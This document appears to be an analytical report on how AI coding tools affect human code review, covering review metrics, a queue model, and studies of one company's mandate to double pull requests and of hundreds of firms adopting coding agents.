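# Human review of AI-generated code: the data on review time, depth and defects

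## How code review works and what can be measured about it

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. Most teams do this through a pull request (PR), a set of proposed changes that the author submits on a platform such as GitHub and that stays open until someone merges or closes it. Code review developed when people typed nearly every line, so how fast they wrote limited how much there was to read.

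AI tools have removed that limit. A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes; a coding agent carries out a programming task largely by itself, often up to submitting the PR. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither is a typical employer of programmers. Anthropic also reports that GitHub received roughly one billion commits (saved sets of edits) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is a yearly pace of about 14 billion, and the number of reviewers has not grown fourteenfold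 to match.

### From submission to merge

In an invented example, an author makes the first edit at 9:00 on Monday and opens a pull request at 14:00. Within a minute, an automated reviewer (an AI system that comments on or approves pull requests) posts three comments. The author or a routing tool has also picked a human reviewer, who is busy and doesn't open the change until 9:35 on Tuesday. The reviewer reads for 25 minutes and at 10:00 leaves a comment on one line asking for better error handling. The author revises the code that afternoon. At 14:50 on Wednesday, the reviewer reads the new version for ten minutes and approves it, and the author merges it at 15:00.

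*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary process, in which reviewers inspect the code, comment, wait for revisions, and then accept or reject it. The PR was open for 49 hours, and a person read it for 35 minutes, a little over one percent of that time.

### What review is for

Finding bugs is only one reason programmers review code. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 85% of respondents strongly agreed that review is important. The two most common reasons they gave were better code and shared knowledge.

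In 2013 the researchers Bacchelli and Bird described "modern" code review as informal, tool-based and regular, a definition that *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) repeats. They found that catching defects was a primary motive for review, but that most comments concerned style, minor improvements and questions about what the author intended. *The End of Code Review* (2026) emphasizes this result and a blunter one from Microsoft, that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. That paper argues that coding agents make human inspection obsolete, and evidence of review's weaknesses supports its case. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) cites studies in which review helped find defects, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites others that link participation in review to later software quality. The two sets of findings are compatible if reviewers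 make many minor comments and occasionally catch a serious defect.

Review also provides accountability, because a person other than the author has agreed to the change and can answer for it. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software-security foundation, require human review of every PR, partly for this reason. The company StrongDM, by contrast, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

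Platform logs record little about learning or responsibility, so most numbers in this field measure speed and volume. A few measure defects, though rather weakly.

### The measures and their blind spots

Throughput is the number of PRs opened or merged per developer in a period. It is popular largely because it is easy to count. But a one-line fix counts as much as a thousand-line feature, and design work, meetings and mentoring don't count at all. Counting lines of code is no better. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

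Review latency is the elapsed time a PR spends waiting for and undergoing review. The part before a human first looks at the PR is the pickup time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one company that set out to double its PR output, calls the rest "review lead". It adds the coding time before submission to the review latency to get a total cycle time. For the invented PR, pickup took 20 hours and review lead 29, giving a review latency of 49 hours, and the 5 hours of coding bring the total cycle time to 54.

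Small differences in definition change these figures a lot. Logs don't record when someone looks at a change, so researchers stop the pickup clock at the first human comment or review, and the reviewer's 25 minutes of reading on Tuesday morning count as waiting time. Counting an automated remark as the first review causes a larger error. Pickup falls from 20 hours to one minute and review lead grows by the same amount, which is why He and colleagues ignore bots when they set the boundary. GitHub offers its customers a ready-made figure for the time from a PR's creation to its first review, but the announcement, *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API*, gives no rule for reviews by bots. The metric also covers only merged PRs, so it excludes a change that sat for three weeks until its author gave up. The field's name begins with "avg", but its value is a median.

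Review effort is the time people spend examining changes. It is the measure most worth having, but hardly anyone records it, so surveys are the usual substitute. In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at a large software company, the median respondent reported reviewing for 6–10 hours a week. That answer depends on memory, and review time could rise by two-thirds, from 6 hours to 10, without changing it.

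Human review coverage is the share of PRs that at least one person other than the author reviews. It counts every review equally, however long or careful it was. It also doesn't show whether the remaining PRs went unreviewed through neglect or by policy. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes RADAR, a system Meta built to pick out low-risk changes and replace human review of them with automated checks, so that people can concentrate on riskier ones. Such a system lowers coverage by design. Whether that is a loss depends on which changes people no longer review, which coverage doesn't measure.

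Review depth is how closely a reviewer examines a change. Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from comments, requests for changes, or comments per thousand lines. A silent approval, one without any written comment, counts as shallow, although the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong. Comment counts can also overstate what a review achieved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes a useful comment from a repaired problem, because the code's author may fix only part of what the reviewer raised, or a later change may undo the fix. Here too, researchers first have to exclude bot activity. In the company He and colleagues studied, bots accounted for about 38% of review records, and review bots for about half of all comments.

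The most common measure of what happens after a merge is the revert, a change that undoes an earlier merged change. Reverts are easy to find in the logs, but counting them misses faults that a team repairs with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The share of PRs reverted can also be falsely reassuring. If a company goes from 20 reverts in 1,000 PRs to 40 in 2,500, the share drops from 2% to 1.6% even though the number of reverts has doubled.

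A defect escapes when it passes review and people find it only after the code is merged or released. Defect escape is closer to what users care about, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to notice the fault and trace it to a particular PR. Recent code has had less time to fail, so the newest months, which also have the most AI-generated code, will look less defective than they are until more of their bugs are reported.

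### Why latency is not effort

Longer latency does not necessarily mean that reviewers are working harder on each change, as a simple queue shows.

Suppose one reviewer can finish m PRs a day on average, and a new ones arrive each day, at random moments and needing varying amounts of work. A PR that arrives finds L others in the system on average. It has to wait for those L reviews and then for its own, each taking 1/m of a day, so its average time in the system is W = (L + 1)/m. The number in the system is also the number that arrive during one average stay, L = aW. Putting the second equation into the first gives

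W = 1/(m − a).

If a reviewer can handle 10 PRs in an eight-hour day, each takes 48 minutes. When 7 PRs arrive a day, the reviewer is at 70% of capacity, and a PR spends on average 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a working day (2 hours 40 minutes), waiting and being reviewed. At 8.5 arrivals a day, which is 85% of capacity, that time doubles to 1/1.5, or two-thirds of a day. Each PR still gets 48 minutes of reading, and the reviewer's total reading time rises by only about a fifth, from 5.6 hours a day to 6.8. At 95% of capacity, the average time from arrival to completed review is two working days.

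The formula also shows that latency can improve because reviewing gets worse. If the overloaded reviewer starts skimming and spends 30 minutes on each PR, capacity rises to 16 a day. With 8.5 arrivals a day, the average stay falls to 1/7.5 of a day, or about 64 minutes, which is far shorter than before the rush began. A manager who tracked only latency would see the improvement but not the decline in review quality that caused it.

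When arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. Real teams don't let that happen for long: they skim, let some changes through unread, hand work to automated reviewers, or find more people. Real review is also more complicated than one person working through one queue, so the exact numbers should not be applied to any actual company. The steep rise near full capacity still applies, as does the need to look at coverage and depth before interpreting a change in latency.

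### Comparing adopters with everyone else

Several of the larger studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers who adopt a coding agent in March go from 10 PRs a month to 16, while colleagues without it go from 8 to 10. The adopters gained 6, but the others gained 2 without an agent, perhaps because a product launch was coming up, so the method attributes 6 − 2 = 4 PRs a month to the agent. This is a causal estimate only if the adopters would also have gained 2 without the agent, an assumption called "parallel trends". The assumption is more believable if the two groups' PR counts changed by similar amounts in the months before March, but earlier data can't prove it.

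Developers usually adopt the tool at different times, which can distort the comparison. Someone who adopted in January can end up in the comparison group for someone who adopts in June, even though the January adopter's output may still be rising because of the tool. He et al. therefore check their results with newer versions of the method that compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet.

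The method has a further weakness when the outcome is review itself. Comparing adopters with non-adopters cancels out any change that reaches both groups in the same month, so it misses the effect of an automated reviewer that a company switches on for all PRs at once. It can also miss congestion, because adopters and non-adopters often wait for the same reviewers. If the adopters' extra PRs double the wait for everyone, the difference between the groups is zero, which could be misread as evidence that AI had no effect on latency.

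### Problems that recur

At the company that He and colleagues studied, even before early adopters started using AI coding tools, they opened more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. A simple comparison of users with non-users would wrongly attribute this existing difference to the tools.

Identifying AI-written code is harder than it appears from the headline percentages. Studies count a PR as AI-authored when researchers attribute it to AI by a label, an account name or tool logs, and these sources disagree. He and colleagues found that 36 of the 113 developers with no AI use in the tool logs had submitted at least one PR with the company's own "created by AI" label. Company-wide shares of AI-written code are also hard to measure. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experiments.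 The figure of over 80% covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude, and its tracing has gaps. When AI-written changes are misclassified as human, the measured difference between the groups usually shrinks. Once nine in ten PRs carry an AI label, the unlabelled PRs are also an unusual set of changes, which makes them a poor comparison group.

PR size also changes, which affects every per-PR figure. If the typical change grows from 40 lines to 80 and still draws two comments, comments per PR stay flat while comments per thousand lines fall from 50 to 25. Researchers often adjust for size statistically to help determine whether an AI-written change takes longer to review than a human-written change of the same length. The adjusted comparison leaves out any extra time reviewers spend because AI-written changes are longer.

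A count becomes an unreliable measure once people have to meet a target for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers told to double their merged PRs can split one piece of work into two, so any study of their company has to rule that out before treating the count as output. A team required to review everything within a day can just as easily comply by approving changes unread, and its latency, coverage and throughput will all look excellent.

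## One company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its research and development staff to set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company has several hundred engineers and sells other businesses an online platform for customer support. It pays for commercial AI coding tools and doesn't limit how much its developers use them.

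The company gave him and his colleagues its GitHub history and AI-tool logs, and they agreed not to name it. The version of their paper dated December 2, 2026 covers 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026, including almost a year and a half of data from before the email. The company took no part in the analysis, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the data are proprietary.

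The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month between January and April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By the email's measure, which counts only merged PRs and includes engineers who had none that month, output rose 2.31-fold. New hires don't explain the increase, since output rose 2.15-fold among the 246 developers who were active at both the start and the end.

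### How much of the doubling AI explains

The logs show in which months each developer used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Early adopters were more prolific to begin with, so He and colleagues use difference-in-differences instead of comparing users with non-users directly. They keep the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted AI during the study and 113 never did, according to the logs. Their preferred model is

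log(PRs by developer i in month t) = aᵢ + cₜ + b × (1 if i used AI in month t, otherwise 0) + error.

The constant aᵢ, which is different for each developer, accounts for lasting differences in how much people produce. The constant cₜ, which is different for each calendar month, accounts for anything that changed everyone's output together, such as a holiday or the mandate itself. The coefficient b measures the change in a developer's output when that developer uses AI, beyond the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The estimate of b is 0.201. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this corresponds to e^0.201 = 1.22 times as many PRs, or 22% more.

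A single fixed increase at adoption is a crude description if the gain grows with use, so the researchers add a term for the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated by the previous month. With this term included, the increase at adoption is about 12%, and each doubling of the accumulated lines is associated with roughly 1.7% more PRs a month. At the usage levels of April 2026, the two together imply 1.46 times the output without AI. This is the paper's main estimate, which it rounds to "1.5×".

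Most of that 1.46 comes from accumulated use, but the evidence that this part is causal is weaker, because a developer who ships a lot for any reason will also accumulate AI-written lines. He and colleagues therefore call this part an association and rely on its direction more than its size. They also find that the top quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26% and light users gained nothing, but this comparison has the same problem because they grouped people by how much AI they ended up using. The gain did not grow steadily with time since adoption. It was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. The amount of AI-written code predicts a developer's output better than time since adoption does.

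The estimate also depends on who is in the comparison group. The two newer methods that leave earlier adopters out of that group give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. But after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use, which left few people to compare with. The logs also miss some AI use, since some PRs from supposed non-users carried AI labels. When the researchers count a labelled PR as adoption, the effect in their simplest model rises from 42% to 51%, so the missing records probably hide some of the gain.

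The remaining factor of about 1.4 (2.09 divided by 1.46) is a rise that users and non-users shared. Better models, unlogged AI tools or pressure to meet the target could have caused it. The researchers tested whether AI users' output rose relative to non-users' after each of three Anthropic model releases and found no significant increase. The test was weak because there were so few non-users, and it could not detect an improvement that reached everyone at once.

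### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. PRs would have shrunk if developers had met the target by splitting their work. At April 2026 usage, the model implies 2.1 times as many feature PRs per developer and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many PRs overall, so the added PRs were not mostly routine chores.

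Longer hours explain some of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and work outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of all their activity. He and colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the increase to the extra days.

These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they provide little evidence of the code's value. AI tools can write verbose code, and lines per PR rose while files per PR did not. The evidence on lines also weakens under the stricter comparison, which adds calendar-month constants to the model. Adopters still open significantly more PRs than their colleagues, but the increase in lines changed is only about 6% and is not distinguishable from zero. The sorting into features and fixes relies on PR titles, which AI tools write in a more regular format than people do, and a third of all PRs fit no category.

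A much larger study from Microsoft found a gain of similar size. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. They compared weeks in which an engineer used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, with weeks in which the same engineer did not. They also held constant the hours spent in coding programs and web browsers, so that longer hours wouldn't explain the difference. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more PRs in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use, and only slightly more than that, 40.5%, in their heaviest-use weeks.

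The researchers tested other explanations for this result. If it reflected weeks of general enthusiasm for AI, engineers should also have produced more PRs in weeks when they used Copilot in Word or Teams, but the largest such difference was about 3%. If a team's release deadline were driving both Copilot use and output, an engineer's use should have predicted teammates' PRs, but it did so by only 1–2%. The gain was largest, at 70%, for PRs that touched seven or more files, which is hard to explain by engineers splitting their work into smaller PRs. The researchers can't rule out that engineers use Copilot in weeks when their tasks happen to be easy or well suited to it. All three work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

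The 40.5% and 1.46 times figures measure different things. Heilman and colleagues hold working time fixed, so their figure leaves out any extra PRs that engineers write in the time Copilot saves them. He and colleagues count everything that changes when a developer adopts AI, including longer working days, and most of their adopters moved to an agent that can write a whole change. The 22% gain in months with any AI use is a fairer match for the Microsoft result. The three levels of Copilot use average about 34%. Both studies support a gain of tens of percent, and neither shows that the tools alone doubled anyone's output.

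In one of the Microsoft checks, engineers also gave more reviews in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they weren't finding time to write by neglecting their colleagues' PRs. But they wrote and reviewed more in the same number of hours, so they spent less time on the average PR or review. The study doesn't show whether they saved that time on writing or on reviewing.

### Who read the extra code

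At the company with the mandate, total PR volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to 1.5 times. PRs per author grew to 2.09 times, so the number of authors must also have grown to roughly 1.5 times (3.1 divided by 2.09). The ratio of reviewers to authors therefore stayed about the same, and reviewers fell behind because each author was producing twice as much.

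He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. Their figure matches the growth in total PRs divided by the growth in reviewers (3.1/1.5), so it apparently includes PRs that no person reviewed. That makes it closer to the number of PRs available per reviewer than to the number each reviewer actually reviewed.

The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which the researchers call substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half of all PRs. Automated review rose from about 19% of PRs to about 84%, overtaking human review soon after the mandate.

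The later percentages apply to a total three times as large, so the shares alone don't show how the number of PRs in each category changed. The counts in the following table are not in the paper; they come from multiplying its shares by its volume figure, with the starting number of PRs set to 100. The paper measures volume against January–April 2025 but doesn't specify in its text which months the shares cover, so the calculation assumes that both cover the same period.

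| What people did with the PR | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of PRs that no other person reviewed increased about ninefold. In the same data, people commented on about two-thirds more PRs than before, so quoting only the fall from 39% to 21% gives the impression that reviewers were doing less.

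The assumption about dates can be partly checked. Dividing the growth in the table by 1.5 gives each reviewer about 1.1 times as many commented PRs as before and 1.9 times as many silent ones. This fits well with a separate report by him and his colleagues that silent approvals per reviewer doubled while commented reviews stayed comparatively flat. It is only a rough check because they count reviews and take the median reviewer, while the table counts PRs. The ninefold figure is also sensitive to its small starting value. If human coverage had begun at 85% instead of 89%, the increase would be between six and seven times.

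On these numbers, the number of commented reviews held steady while the number of PRs grew. Newman and colleagues, who cite this case, write that the load pushed AI review "to largely replace human review". This overstates the change, since people still reviewed two PRs in three, but the direction is correct. Reviewers may still have had more to read, because the typical PR had grown by almost three-quarters, but nobody recorded how long they spent on reviews.

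The average number of human comments per PR rose substantially after the mandate, which seems to conflict with the evidence of thinner review, including the fall in the number of PRs that received a reviewer comment. Reviewers may have concentrated their comments on fewer, more difficult changes. The count may also include PR authors' replies to review bots, which would raise it without anyone reviewing more closely.

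If 84% of PRs had an automated review and 68% had a human one, at least 52% had both. At least half of the 32% without a human review had an automated one, and at most 16% of all PRs had no review. How reassuring that is depends on what the automated reviewers catch. Elsewhere, at the large company where Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

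AI-written PRs seem to have been no more likely than others to go unread. He and colleagues compared PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the company's "created by AI" label made practically no difference to the chance of a human review. The share of PRs that got a human review fell both for those with the label and for those without it. By April 2026 the distinction hardly mattered, because about 90% of PRs carried the label.

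### Slower reviews in a company that looked fast again

AI-authored PRs took longer to get through human review. After the mandate, PRs labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure than unlabelled PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month. Their pickup time was about 15% longer, and their total cycle time, measured from the first saved edit, was 22% longer. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review than unlabelled PRs.

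He and colleagues take this combination to mean that reviewers engaged more with AI-written changes, and that authors did not have to redo them more often. That may be right, but the extra time may not have been spent reading. Review time also includes the wait for a PR's author to answer, and an author with several agent-written changes open may be slow to respond. The company also applies the AI label by a rule that the researchers neither observed nor controlled, and the labeled changes may be harder in ways that line and file counts don't capture. Late in the period, the company began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened human-review times for many of them, so the researchers think 20% is, if anything, too low.

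Across the company, the 90th percentile of total cycle time for merged PRs rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged PRs each took more than about 66 hours.

Among PRs that received a written human comment, the recovery was only partial. The same measure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The share of merged PRs with a commented review fell from a pre-mandate high of about 48% to about 21%, and the rest went through faster routes that pulled the overall figure down. The company shortened its delays mostly by sending fewer changes through close review.

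The remaining ten-hour difference, between 63 and 73 hours, is harder to interpret. If people approve simple changes without comment, the changes that still attract comments will be more difficult on average, and difficult changes take longer even when reviewers are no busier. This could explain some or all of the difference, but it could hardly explain the drop in the share of changes that people commented on.

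### Flat reverts and what they could miss

He and colleagues found that the share of PRs that were reverts stayed flat, though one might expect more code to go wrong if people were reading less of it. They take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Growing PR volume dilutes the share, and they point out that reverts also miss production incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

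At April 2026 usage, the model's estimates imply about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before AI. Reverts fell as a share of PRs only because PRs of all kinds rose more, to 1.8 times their earlier level. Whether this is bad news depends on whether one cares more about the share of changes that are reverted or about how often the company has to undo something.

After the mandate, AI-labelled PRs were about 6.7 percentage points less likely than other PRs to be reverts, which undo earlier changes. This may be because developers can create a revert by clicking a button. The figure doesn't measure how often developers later reverted AI-written changes.

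To test more directly whether authors had to fix what they had merged, the researchers checked whether each PR merged after the mandate was followed within a week by a bug-fix PR from the same author in the same repository. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled PRs, from a base of 45.5%. But authors with AI-labelled PRs were busier in general, and they also opened a new feature PR 4.8 points more often. The difference between the two increases was statistically indistinguishable from zero, both after one week and after two.

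Comparing fixes with features is a sensible way to separate repair work from overall activity. But almost half of all merged PRs had a "follow-up fix" within a week, and many of those fixes must have had nothing to do with the earlier change. The test also misses faults that a colleague repairs and faults that appear more than a week later.

A more basic limit is that the test compares AI-labelled with unlabelled changes from the same months, when both were getting less review. If lighter review let more faults through in all code, the comparison would not show it. The result is therefore modest evidence that AI-authored changes were no worse than the others made at the time, and almost no evidence about the effect of lighter review. Bug-fix PRs per developer rose faster than any other type, but without the company's issue tracker the researchers can't tell whether those fixes dealt with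 old faults or new ones.

### What caused the change in review

The throughput estimates have an imperfect comparison group, but most of the review figures have none. Automated review reached all developers at about the same time, so the comparison can't measure its effect. He and colleagues therefore describe the fall in human review coverage at the company without estimating how much of it AI adoption caused.

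In the one individual-level comparison, developers' approvals without comment rose faster than their reviews with comments after they adopted AI. This links shallower reviewing to personal adoption and not just to the passage of time. However, the comparison adjusts for the mandate with a single before-and-after term, which can't remove a gradual change in how everyone at the company reviewed code.

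The mandate itself is a serious rival explanation for the thinner reviews. The company told its engineers that merged PRs were what counted and set no matching goal for reviews. A reviewer could help a colleague's count by approving quickly instead of leaving a long list of comments. Reviews might have become somewhat thinner under that target even if people had written all the code themselves. Management also made its own decisions about review, including the late move to automatic approval. Those decisions may have been reasonable responses to the volume, but another company with the same volume could have hired more reviewers or capped open PRs.

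The company was also an unusually favorable setting for AI. By April 2026 it was spending an average of $856 a month per developer on Claude Code alone, up from $42 the previous July. Much of its code was new, and adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues consider their throughput estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

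The review figures may not be an upper bound, though. A company with tighter budgets and older code would probably generate less extra code to review, but it might also have fewer spare reviewers or no automated ones. Budgets, training and review policy were the same for everyone at this company, so measuring how much each of them mattered would require comparing many firms.

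## Hundreds of firms before and after adopting coding agents

Comparing many firms that adopted AI at different times helps to separate its effects from those of one company's targets and review policies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, make this comparison with records from Jellyfish, a provider of software that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. The records combine personnel data, calendars, activity on code platforms such as GitHub, task records from issue trackers such as Jira, and usage logs for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary information but did not review its science.

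The paper's versions conflict on an important point. The version dated August 4, 2026 covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. A revision of November 14 covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data to August 2026. The November figures are second-hand, from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), an essay by Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software design. The August figures on review are also second-hand, from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article the magazine labels as AI-generated.

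The five extra months matter because agent use was growing fast. Agents opened 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The August version's data stop before most of that growth.

### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

The study applies a staggered difference-in-differences design to whole firms instead of individual developers. For example, if one firm licenses a coding agent in March 2025 and another in October, the second serves as a comparison for the first until October, alongside firms that never adopt.

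Chen and Stratton defend the parallel trends assumption by arguing that a company has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot before it buys software, and that the time this takes varies for reasons unrelated to the firm's growth. This is believable when one firm adopts four months after another, but less so when a firm waits two years, because that firm may also differ in ways that affect growth.

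Because reviewers seldom work for two firms at once, comparing whole firms also captures the congestion that comparisons between colleagues can miss.

The drawback is a cruder measure of AI use. In an earlier post on Jellyfish's website, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business license for Copilot or Cursor. A firm counts as an adopter from that day even if few of its engineers open the tool, which the researchers say is probably why their productivity estimates are at the low end of recent work. The estimated effect of adoption also includes the effects of whatever else firms did around the same time. For instance, nearly 80% of the firms had an AI review tool by March 2026.

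### Much more code and a little more finished work

Chen and Stratton estimate the effects of coding assistants and coding agents separately. In the August version, assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and PRs by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and PRs by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

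The researchers measure finished work by counting the Jira issues each firm resolves, which normally happens once the code is running in the product. They also count "epics", which are whole projects or features. In the August version, both counts rose slightly for both kinds of tool, but not significantly.

| Change after adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
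| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | Not significant; more than +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Review time (in November, submission to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per PR | +35% | +38.6% |

The versions disagree only in the row for issues. The August data ruled out an increase of more than 12%, and the November estimate is 13.7%. Both can be right, because the sample changed and the later data include months when agents were better and did more of the work. In October the press reported the August result under headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). By November the best available estimate was that firms finished somewhat more software, but the result was borderline and the true effect could be near zero.

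Both versions provide evidence of a gap between code and completed work. In November, the gain in issues was a little under 40% of the gain in PRs.

The gap would be misleading if agents had led teams to put more work into each issue. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and the average prediction didn't change after adoption. This check misses work that never gets an issue. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy up old code, which could produce three PRs but no Jira entry, so the count would leave out any benefit to the firm.

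### Longer reviews, and why a delay alone doesn't reduce output

In the August version, average review time rose 49% after firms adopted agents. The share of PRs on which a reviewer requested changes nearly doubled, rising 12 percentage points from a base of 13%. Pipeline Mag recounts an interview from the paper with a junior engineer whose project had only one authorized approver, a senior colleague who could review the engineer's work about once a week.

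The November version splits the delay into two parts. PRs waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then took 58.5% longer. "Active review" is also elapsed time, not time spent reading. The total from submission to approval rose by only 56.1%. A total can't grow by a smaller percentage than both of its parts, so the three figures must come from different sets of PRs or use different definitions. The discrepancy is small, and all three increases are above 50%.

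Review reduces output only if unreviewed PRs pile up, authors give up on them, or reviewing takes people away from other work. A longer wait alone does not explain why firms finished so little extra work. If every PR takes three days to approve instead of two, a team still completes the same number a month, each a day later.

There is some evidence for the last of these. By Woodruff's account, Chen and Stratton estimate that after adoption the labor firms devote to coding fell by 22.7% and the labor they devote to review rose by 43.4%. In the August version, the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. Firms apparently made this shift with their existing staff, since Chen and Stratton find no significant change in employment. Their August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the number of engineers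 could still have fallen substantially.

Reassigning people to review may also get harder as more people are moved, because 82.8% of the reviews were done by someone already familiar with the code, and familiarity takes time to build. Woodruff writes that random assignment would have put a familiar reviewer on 17.2% of reviews. But the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews done by people who didn't know the code.

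### More drafts or worse drafts

Chen and Stratton explain the slowdown with a model in which AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code developers submit. Reviewers have more to read when there are more drafts or when worse drafts each need more reading. If the problem is quality, the paper says relief "would require improvements in the technology itself", as quoted by Pipeline Mag.

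One would expect longer waits either way. Suppose the workforce is stable, so that the 14% rise in the share of workers reviewing means 14% more reviewers. With 23% more PRs, each reviewer then has about 8% more to review (1.23 divided by 1.14). A reviewer who can handle 10 PRs a day and used to receive 8.1 will now receive about 8.7. By the queue formula W = 1/(m − a), that lengthens the average stay by about half, close to the observed 49%, even if the drafts got no worse. Real reviewers may have had more spare capacity than this, in which case volume would explain less of the increase.

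PR size didn't change significantly in the August version, so it's unlikely that each review takes longer just because there is more to read in it. But the number of PRs rose by 23%, so there was more code to review in total. Pipeline Mag's conclusion that the bottleneck is "the draft, not the pile" doesn't account for this increase.

After adoption, reviewers requested changes on nearly twice the share of PRs, which is the best evidence that higher volume alone doesn't explain how review changed. Overloaded reviewers might be expected to skim and request fewer changes per PR. The increase means that either the drafts got worse or reviewers became more demanding.

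The rise in comments is weaker evidence than it appears, because automated reviewers also write comments. Pipeline Mag reports that by March 2026, AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments, although they appeared on only 10.8% of PRs. It doesn't specify whether the 35% increase includes those comments. If it does, and if there were practically none before adoption, human comments per PR rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04).

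A stripped-down calculation, much simpler than Chen and Stratton's model, gives an idea of how the two causes combine. Suppose N drafts arrive in a month, each reading takes h hours, and at every reading there is a chance q that the reviewer sends the draft back. A draft then needs 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) readings on average, and total review time is

N × h / (1 − q).

After adoption, the number of PRs (N) rises by 23%, and the probability that a reading leads to another round (q) goes from 0.13 to 0.25. Readings per PR therefore increase by 16%, from 1.15 to 1.33. If each reading takes as long as before, total review time increases by 43% (1.23 × 1.16), and the additional PRs contribute more to that increase than the extra rounds do. If review time per PR had instead risen by 35%, as comments did, it would contribute more than the additional PRs.

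The November labor estimates are stronger evidence that review labor rose mainly because there were more PRs, rather than because reviewers worked much harder on each one. Review labor rose by 43.4% and PRs by 35.7%, so labor per PR rose by only about 6%. Lines of code per PR also rose by about 6% (1.44 divided by 1.357), so labor per line stayed roughly the same. These ratios combine separate estimates, each with its own margin of error, and the labor figures may depend on the model's assumptions.

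So volume probably accounts for most of the added workload, but it doesn't explain why reviewers ask for changes so often. Even if quality is the problem, hiring reviewers could ease the workload, because they could reread returned drafts as well as read new ones. Pipeline Mag's suggestion that hiring would target the wrong cause in that case therefore doesn't hold, at least for the workload.

Chen and Stratton also use their model to project software output to 2031. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, and rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. The two projections show how much the model's results depend on review, but they are not evidence that review will remain the constraint.

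### Stricter reviewers, cheaper fixes and skipped reviews

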